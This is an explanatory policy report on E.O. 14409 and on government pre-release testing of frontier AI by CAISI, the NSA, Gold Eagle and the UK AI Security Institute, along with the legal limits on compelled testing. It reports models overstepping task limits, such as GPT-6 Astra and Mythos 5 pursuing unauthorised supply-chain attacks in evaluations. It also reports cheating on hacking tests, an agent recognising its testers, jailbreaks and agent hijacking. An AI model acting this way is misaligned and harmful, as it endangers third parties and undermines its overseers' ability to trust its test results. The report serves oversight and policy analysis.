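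The schedule is plausible if everyone agrees and nothing goes wrong. But if the company thinks the director made a mistake on day −5, the order gives it no way to appeal. The company may never have seen the benchmark or the threshold, so it can hardly dispute the score. It can, however, keep the model and launch without a review. A company that wants the designation, perhaps because hospitals and banks would trust a model the government had examined, also has no way to challenge a refusal.

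On day 12, testers find that the model can break into a kind of network that many power companies use. They may tell the company, but the order requires them to share assessments only "as appropriate". Officials could ask for a delay or a smaller group of early users, as they did with GPT-5.6, and the company could refuse. The order's clearinghouse for software flaws would be an obvious place to report the weakness so that the network's makers could fix it. But no provision requires the testers to report it there, and the NSA, which also spies on foreign networks, may have reasons to keep it secret.

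If the testers have not finished by day 30, the company may go ahead, because the order gives the government a period of access but does not require a verdict. If the government says nothing, that counts as neither approval nor refusal. The testers could ask for another two weeks, and the order does not forbid the company to agree. The 20 early users would then have to wait or start while the government was still testing. It is also unclear whether the government must give up its access on day 30 or may keep it while the early users use the model.

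AI companies keep improving a model until launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the company in this example replaces its model with a better one on day 20, the order has no rule on whether the 30 days start again or whether the director's decision carries over. Officials reportedly prefer nearly finished versions, which makes a large change before launch less likely. But if the company gives the released model new hacking tools on day 60, it could not tell from the public text whether it had an updated model or a new one to submit.

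## Which government bodies test models, and how they work with companies

The government already had a body for testing unreleased models when Trump signed E.O. 14409. That body, CAISI, is a centre inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The order does not mention CAISI and directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a new test, so there are now two arrangements. CAISI tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks under its own agreements with companies, while the test under the order measures only hacking ability.

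### CAISI's agreements with companies

CAISI cannot require companies to provide models, so it relies on voluntary written agreements called memoranda of understanding. The first two date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI would each give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and would work with it on research into how to measure and reduce risks.

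Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined later. NIST announced their agreements on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, one day after the New York Times reported on the proposed working group. By then CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Neither of NIST's announcements included the text of an agreement, so it is hard to tell which terms changed. NIST later removed the May press release from its website, according to an editor's note at Cybersecurity Dive that gave no reason.

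According to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee in March, companies give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. They also waive their terms of service so that officials can try to jailbreak the models and probe them for security problems. In return, CAISI shares its results in confidence with each company, which can use them to improve its safeguards.

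Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, NIST said in May. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which is useful because a realistic test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may contain secrets.

By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST's wording does not make clear how many of these took place before release, because the agreements also cover testing after release.

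Some of CAISI's work needs no agreement with the developer. It evaluates Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, whose weights are public. It also studies agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in files or messages to make the AI agent reading them work for the attacker. For these tests, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. Another system searches for attacks automatically with an evolutionary method that produces many attacks, keeps the most effective and varies them again. CAISI also has research agreements with outside evaluators and universities, including METR, RAND and Carnegie Mellon. Some of these agreements give it access to private benchmarks.

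Companies have their own reasons to take part. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies cannot do tests tied to national security alone and must work closely with governments on them. Devin Lynch, a former official at the Office of the National Cyber Director, was more cautious, writing in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that CAISI should publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with".

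The agreements do not cover every leading developer. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in late June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review.

CAISI has a small budget. For fiscal year 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's research on AI and how to measure it, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion. House members (2026) have since urged the appropriations committees to fund NIST's AI work fully. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that the administration wants to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes overall from about $844 million to $729 million.

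The centre has also changed directors this year. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, had only recently taken over when CAISI announced the May agreements.

### The TRAINS Taskforce and the course of a joint test

Much of the knowledge needed to test for dangerous capabilities lies outside the Commerce Department. Few people at a standards institute know how to build a nuclear weapon or break into a military network. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired and CAISI now chairs. The founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

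- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. Members contribute specialists and technical infrastructure, and together they develop new tests and carry out risk assessments and red-team exercises. The subjects include nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

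Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten Energy Department laboratories, sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI, according to PNNL (2024). Baweja described the job as evaluating models before deployment to find out what risks they might pose to the public and whether people could use them for harm.

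NIST has described the stages of a joint test in general terms. Put in order, they look like this:

1. The company gives CAISI access to the model, often in a version with weakened safeguards, and waives the terms of service that would forbid attacks on it.
2. CAISI brings in taskforce members who know the subject, such as CISA or the NSA for hacking.
3. Officials and laboratory scientists run the tests, in a classified environment if necessary.
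4. CAISI reports the results to the company in confidence and passes findings to national security agencies for use in their own work.
5. The company decides what to change.

Company staff prepare the model and deal with the results, while officials do most of the testing. Company staff have also helped during testing, though, by telling testers what they expected a model to do, which a former official described to CyberScoop as "hand holding". Officials give feedback on safety improvements, but NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". A company could read a worrying report, change nothing and release the model without breaking any term that NIST has described.

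The public may never see a test report. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI published some of its evaluations, but in June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told it to pause publication. According to the Journal's story, as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause would last while agencies implemented E.O. 14409, and CAISI was expected to keep testing internally.

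Less is known about how tests under the order work. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that in August a White House official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results.

### The British institute as a partner

CAISI's closest foreign counterpart is Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The two have worked together since the start. In 2024, NIST said the US institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on their models "in close collaboration" with the British one. The March 2026 slides list the British institute as a CAISI partner under a memorandum of understanding.

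The British institute is a research body, not a regulator. Like CAISI, it depends on companies for access, and it cannot block a release. White House officials reportedly had a British review in mind when they discussed a formal process in May, but the institute's work does not include approving models.

It can publish its results, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview. This gives customers and other governments information they can act on, even if the company ignores the findings. CAISI lost much of the influence that comes from publishing when officials told it to pause its reports.

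### Who leads under E.O. 14409

The order divides the work among agencies by using two different words. Some officials "shall" do a task, and others are there "in consultation". The table follows the text in the Federal Register:

| Body | Building the test and framework | Deciding which models are covered | Clearinghouse for software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Joint lead | Not named | Lead |
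| NSA | Joint lead | Director decides | Consulted |
| CISA | Joint lead | Consulted | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science and technology assistant | Consulted | Consulted | Not named |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Consulted | Not named | Not named |
| Energy Department | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Biden's order put Commerce in charge of both company reports and testing guidance. A Commerce body also chaired the TRAINS Taskforce, which included the NSA as a member. E.O. 14409 roughly reverses these roles, as the NSA now helps lead the work and decides the outcome, while Commerce advises on the design.

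Security agencies have only partly taken over from civilian ones. Two of the three joint leads, the Treasury and CISA, are civilian, but the NSA, an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, makes the decision that affects a company most directly.

The change also looked like a defeat for Commerce inside the administration. The Wall Street Journal called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and its sources said some officials thought a new group was getting work that CAISI already did. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking that CAISI keep its role alongside the NSA and be allowed to publish where possible. His letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise, so he was asking for the two bodies to divide the work.

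A practical argument for his request is that CAISI and the taskforce cover the chemical and biological risks that the order's test leaves out.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, formally has only a consultative role in all three tasks, but his office briefed companies on the draft order in May, and he was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. The order also has the agencies consult the White House chief of staff through him. A company that wanted to know where the policy was heading would probably have learned more from his office than from some of the agencies formally in charge.

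### Staff and money at the lead agencies

The order provided no new money, so the agencies must build and run the test from existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service told Congress that the scale of the resources and the division of the technical work were unclear.

CISA is in the weakest position. It had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in spring 2026 than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) puts the loss at a third of the workforce, which would leave roughly 2,000 people. Nearly all senior career officials had also left, and as of June the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The administration's 2027 budget would cut another $707 million from CISA, about 25 times what it would give CAISI.

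The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, also doubts that the Treasury is the right agency to fill the gap. It grants that the Treasury knows the threats to banks but argues that the department lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response to AI risks. Bessent has described the Treasury's role mainly as protecting financial institutions.

The NSA does not publish its budget or the size of its workforce. The Brennan Center reports that the agency escaped steep cuts but lost leaders in 2025 in what the centre calls a politically motivated purge. Of the three, the NSA has the most obvious claim to expertise in hacking. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that it has been experimenting with versions of Mythos, a frontier model, to test the defences of US military networks and assess how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging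 to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency's deputy director did not say in August whether any developer had given it an unreleased model.

The order expands recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, which could help, but slowly. The programme began in December 2025 and had brought in only ten employees by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). For now, the agencies may have to borrow testers from CAISI or the national laboratories, which the order permits by letting them coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

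### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the NSA's AI Security Center a part in helping AI companies protect themselves. The NSA, together with the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence, was to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October 2026.

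The purpose of these partnerships is to secure American AI technology, including against malicious distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on another model's outputs without permission. The partners may share intelligence about threats, run red-team exercises together, vet staff and improve the security of data centres. They may also do security research that companies could not do alone. The partnerships mainly benefit the company, because the NSA helps protect its model from theft. In a review under E.O. 14409, the NSA instead measures the danger a model poses to others. A joint red-team exercise could serve both purposes, since people who attack a model to test its developer's protections may also learn what the model can do.

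The memorandum also gave the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence the same 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI used in national security. The president's science and technology assistant and the National Cyber Director were to review the methods before any publication. Other provisions call for a test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it, and a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who could help when needed.

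These methods are meant for systems the government uses, so a company that never sells to the military does not have to follow them. But the NSA is also one of the agencies building the test for covered frontier models, and the methods it develops for that test will probably be related to these.

The memorandum also leaves out the Commerce Department. Its fifteen addressees include the secretaries of the Treasury and Energy but not the Secretary of Commerce, and its text mentions neither NIST nor CAISI. It replaced the Biden-era national security memorandum that the TRAINS Taskforce had set out to implement. The taskforce can continue, since agencies may cooperate by agreement, but it has lost some of its formal backing.

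### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The clearinghouse that E.O. 14409 called for began work in July under the name Gold Eagle. It handles flaws that people use AI models to find in the software run by hospitals, banks and government offices, but it does not evaluate the models themselves. AI can now find flaws faster than engineers can repair them, and several organisations may waste effort by scanning the same code.

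A company or researcher submits a suspected flaw through an intake platform, which the government built with help from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Engineers from government and industry confirm that the flaw is real, rank it by urgency and work on a repair. An official told reporters that Gold Eagle was also building a way to share information about flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The search for flaws would use closed models such as Mythos. Company and government engineers work on the same problem, so they collaborate more closely than in most model testing.

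The Treasury formally leads Gold Eagle, but CISA supplies much of the infrastructure. The program runs within VINCE, a CISA platform for reporting and coordinating vulnerabilities, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, expects the program to most benefit small operators such as local governments, which often cannot look for flaws on their own.

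Funding is also a weak point. The White House (2026) presented Gold Eagle as using "existing authorities and resources", and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

Gold Eagle also depends on companies to report what they find. Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO that companies might hesitate, especially when a flaw has no fix yet, because it was unclear what legal protection they would get. Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. At the launch, that law was due to expire in September 2026. A senior White House official said in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law was not renewed.

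## What testing before release has found and missed

### Joint tests in 2024 and 2025

In the first joint tests on public record, the American and British institutes evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the Claude results on 19 November, after Anthropic had released the model on 22 October, and the o1 results on 18 December, after OpenAI had released that model on 5 December.

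The American testers got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most attempts, using jailbreaks that were already public. They also found that o1 solved 45% of a set of hacking challenges, while the best model they compared it with solved 35%.

In 2025 the institutes worked more on security flaws and on models' behaviour. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, but found two previously unknown security flaws in the released version. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. In November AISI published tests of whether three Claude models acted against their users' intentions. It tested a pre-release version of one of them, Opus 4.5. By the end of the year AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, though not all of them before release.

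### Hacking tests in spring 2026

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before Anthropic gave the model to its partners. AISI later received a stronger version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain that difference, but only the newer version finished Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

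OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well. It solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and became the second model to finish The Last Ones, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes. AISI thinks such abilities increasingly come from general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a company could not easily build a model that is good at software work but bad at hacking.

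Testers also needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works for many different harmful requests.

### The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, was the same model with fewer safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Within days of the launch, US officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, and on 12 June the government imposed export controls on both models.

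Government testers at AISI had already found a jailbreak of their own for Fable 5. They developed it for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper cites the model card, the document in which Anthropic described the model and its tests. Companies normally publish a model card at launch, so AISI very probably did this work before release.

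CAISI's role before the launch is less clear. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) refers to nearly two years of work with US government partners on testing before release. It adds that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But it gives no date for CAISI's test of the original safeguards, so that test may have taken place only after the Amazon report. The new executive order could not have provided a full 30-day review before the launch, because Trump had signed it just a week earlier.

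People who saw the evidence also disagreed about how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, but so could every other model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the White House's report and was not paid by the company, reached a similar one. In an Atlantic interview that Willison (2026) quotes, she called the behaviour "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

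A count by an outside security firm, 0DIN, gives some idea of how much the safeguards had improved. Its testers tried jailbreaks they already knew, and 11 worked on Fable 5 on its first day (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The figures for Anthropic's previous models were 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The count of 11 is a minimum because the model's suspension cut the testing short.

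Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks the harmful ones. It stopped the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company restored public access on 1 July.

More testing time would probably not have prevented this dispute. AISI needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and Anthropic reported that result and released the model anyway. The company and the government had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify delaying or withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them.

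### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 after the model reached "critical" hacking abilities in the company's own safety tests, according to Axios. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

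OpenAI also paused a large training run, which it restarted on 28 August once new security requirements were in place. It strengthened the safeguards against hacking and says it fixed weaknesses that internal and external testers had found. The company released Astra on 3 September, after the government review that Altman later confirmed. The reviewers' findings are not public.

On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Astra did not touch any real system.

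When Astra came out, OpenAI praised it for "respecting task boundaries", but independent tests had already shown it going beyond its instructions, as Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes. About three and a half weeks after customers got the model, AISI measured how often this happened. The hacking test under E.O. 14409 could miss this problem entirely, because a model's skill does not show whether it would attack without being asked.

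OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it found in its own tests that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). In both cases, the company acted on its own testing.

### Zero Energy, the British test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, without human help. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the builders deliberately left no weak route for models to find, unlike in The Last Ones.

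Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main figures:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours cited in the headline and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its simulated networks before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

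The models ran without the cyber safeguards that ordinary customers face. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, so the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access once defenders reacted. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

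A setup mistake also helped the models by giving them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. In effect, they began like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a hardened network than that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately.

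Other conditions may have made the result an underestimate. AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that succeeds every time may be capable of harder attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released it on 17 November with tighter safeguards for riskier hacking requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. OpenAI may have planned these measures anyway, since GPT-6 Astra already had the same rating.

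The dates of several tests show how little time outsiders have had to use the results before a launch:

| Model | Government testing | Release | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Before release | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
| o1 | Before release | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Very probably before release (AISI) | 9 June 2026 | In Anthropic's model card |
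| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised attacks | Date not public | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 10–13 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

### What a 30-day test can show

A month can be enough time to find and fix a fault. SecureBio, a private group that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before release, and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes two layers of protection: the model's training to refuse and separate filters around it. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests.

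After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with full protections had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if the filters failed. This is an unusually well-documented case of an outside test changing a model before launch, although the tester was not a government. The hacking test under E.O. 14409 would not have covered this fault.

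If a model fails to take over a network in 12 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Those 20 attempts would cost a few thousand dollars at the prices in the Zero Energy test.

Test results also depend on how much computing power testers allow for each attempt. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. An agency that uses less computing power than a determined attacker would therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do, no matter how long it has to test.

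Officials also need suitable tests before the 30 days begin. AISI ran its GPT-6.2 Astra tests in four days, but it had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. Models improve substantially in that time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts take, was doubling every 4.7 months. In November 2025 it had estimated eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

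At the February rate, the length of tasks that models can handle would about double during a five-month project. Easy tests soon stop distinguishing between strong models. Meserole told Congress in June that many public hacking benchmarks were close to that point, and that no single method could fully capture what a model can do.

High scores can mislead too. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

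In an experiment published in April, AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A model that recognises its testers could behave better in tests than with customers, although this experiment did not show OpenClaw doing that.

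Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack on a software supplier, and tightened the security of its evaluations. Officials rushing to test a model within 30 days would have less time for such precautions.

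### What METR's deeper access added

Some risks begin before a company submits a model for review, because its staff may already be using the model to write code or run experiments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this problem in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside the companies might be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

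METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other information. METR (2026) reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March. Such access lets reviewers check a company's argument against evidence that the public version leaves out.

They may also learn about mistakes in training that a test of the finished model would not reveal. Anthropic disclosed several in its August 2026 risk report. The examples in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* include one in which Anthropic accidentally trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and another in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. An official who had only the finished model for 30 days could easily miss both.

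On 20 October METR published its review of the misalignment part of that report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training than because the models were not yet capable enough, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

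Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even with this extra access, METR could not establish whether the models were misaligned. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

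## Whether the president can require testing or delay a release

Under E.O. 14409, a company can release a model even after government testers tell it the model is dangerous. To prevent that, a president might try to demand information about the model, have officials test it without the company's consent, or stop the release. Each of these requires separate legal authority. Existing law probably supports some demands for information, but it provides only weak support for compulsory testing and almost none for keeping a model from users inside the United States.

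### The steel seizure case

A presidential order can bind a company only through a power the president already has. The leading case on those powers is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman expected a strike to shut down the steel industry, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief, not on a statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3.

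Courts now mostly use the framework in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts a president's acts by what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on the circumstances.
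- If the act goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest, and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure at the lowest level. Congress had passed laws on when the government could seize private property, and Truman had followed none of them. One of those laws was the Defense Production Act, which Biden later used for AI.

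Suppose a president ordered every developer to hand its frontier models to the NSA for 30 days before release. No statute provides for such a test, so unless government lawyers could fit it into an existing law, the order would be in the zone of twilight at best. The lawyers would argue that protecting power grids and military networks from hackers is part of the president's job. Truman lost with a similar argument, even though the mills made steel for weapons during a war. The Congressional Research Service notes that some bills would require testing before release. A court might infer from them that Congress regards the decision as its own, although unpassed bills are weak evidence of what Congress wants.

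The president's authority would probably be weakest for a ban on release. Congress has written detailed laws on exports and emergency sanctions, and the sanctions law exempts "informational materials". A president who claimed an unwritten power to block a release would be bypassing those limits.

Even a statute might not be enough, because under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear wording from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude from the doctrine that an approval system for AI models would need new legislation.

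### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 so that the government could direct industry during the Korean War. The act serves the "national defense", a term whose definition Congress has repeatedly broadened. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for now using it as a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

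The DPA's clearest power over AI companies is in Section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act. Biden's order did not say which part of the DPA it relied on, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies Section 705 as the main basis for its reporting duties. The Commerce Department had mostly used the section to survey industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Each survey collected information once, whereas Biden wanted ongoing reports. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush criticised even the surveys, saying that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

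Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told a House panel in March 2024 that the president had no authority to impose the order's obligations on private companies. He also said the order would let the government monitor a whole industry for risks unrelated to production, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Other critics argued that the DPA is about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. The institute's memo calls those two arguments legally dubious. The text supports the memo on at least the first argument, because a duty to report is not a restriction. Trump revoked the order before a court ruled on the matter.

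Officials have to run a model to test it, so getting the information a company already has is not enough. The DPA's information powers also cover inspecting a company's books, records and property. Government lawyers could argue that a model is property and that running it is a form of inspection. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, reply that such inspections are usually meant to find weak points in supply chains, and that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any DPA power. A president could instead demand the results of the company's own tests, but officials would then depend on how thorough those tests were.

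Title I of the DPA contains stronger powers. It lets the government move its own orders to the front of a company's queue, which the government does routinely. The government can also make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president chooses. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA, probably Title I, against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

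A priority order could get officials quick access to a model that is already on sale. Before release, the model is not on sale, and the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government when it wants an existing model on different terms. He is more doubtful that the government could force a company to retrain a model, which looks like demanding a new product. An unreleased model falls between these cases because it exists but is not yet on sale.

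To stop a release, a president would have to use Title I of the Defense Production Act to restrict a product rather than to get more of it. The Institute for Law & AI suggests two ways to do this in theory. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or order companies that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and considers it unlikely. During the coronavirus pandemic, agencies used the priorities power to get more masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies, not to keep products off the market.

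Section 708 is the part of the DPA that best suits a joint evaluation, though it does not compel companies to take part. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under the agreements. Competing AI companies could then agree on common safety standards, or even on when to pause, with less fear that a court would treat them as a cartel. E.O. 14409 does not invoke Section 708.

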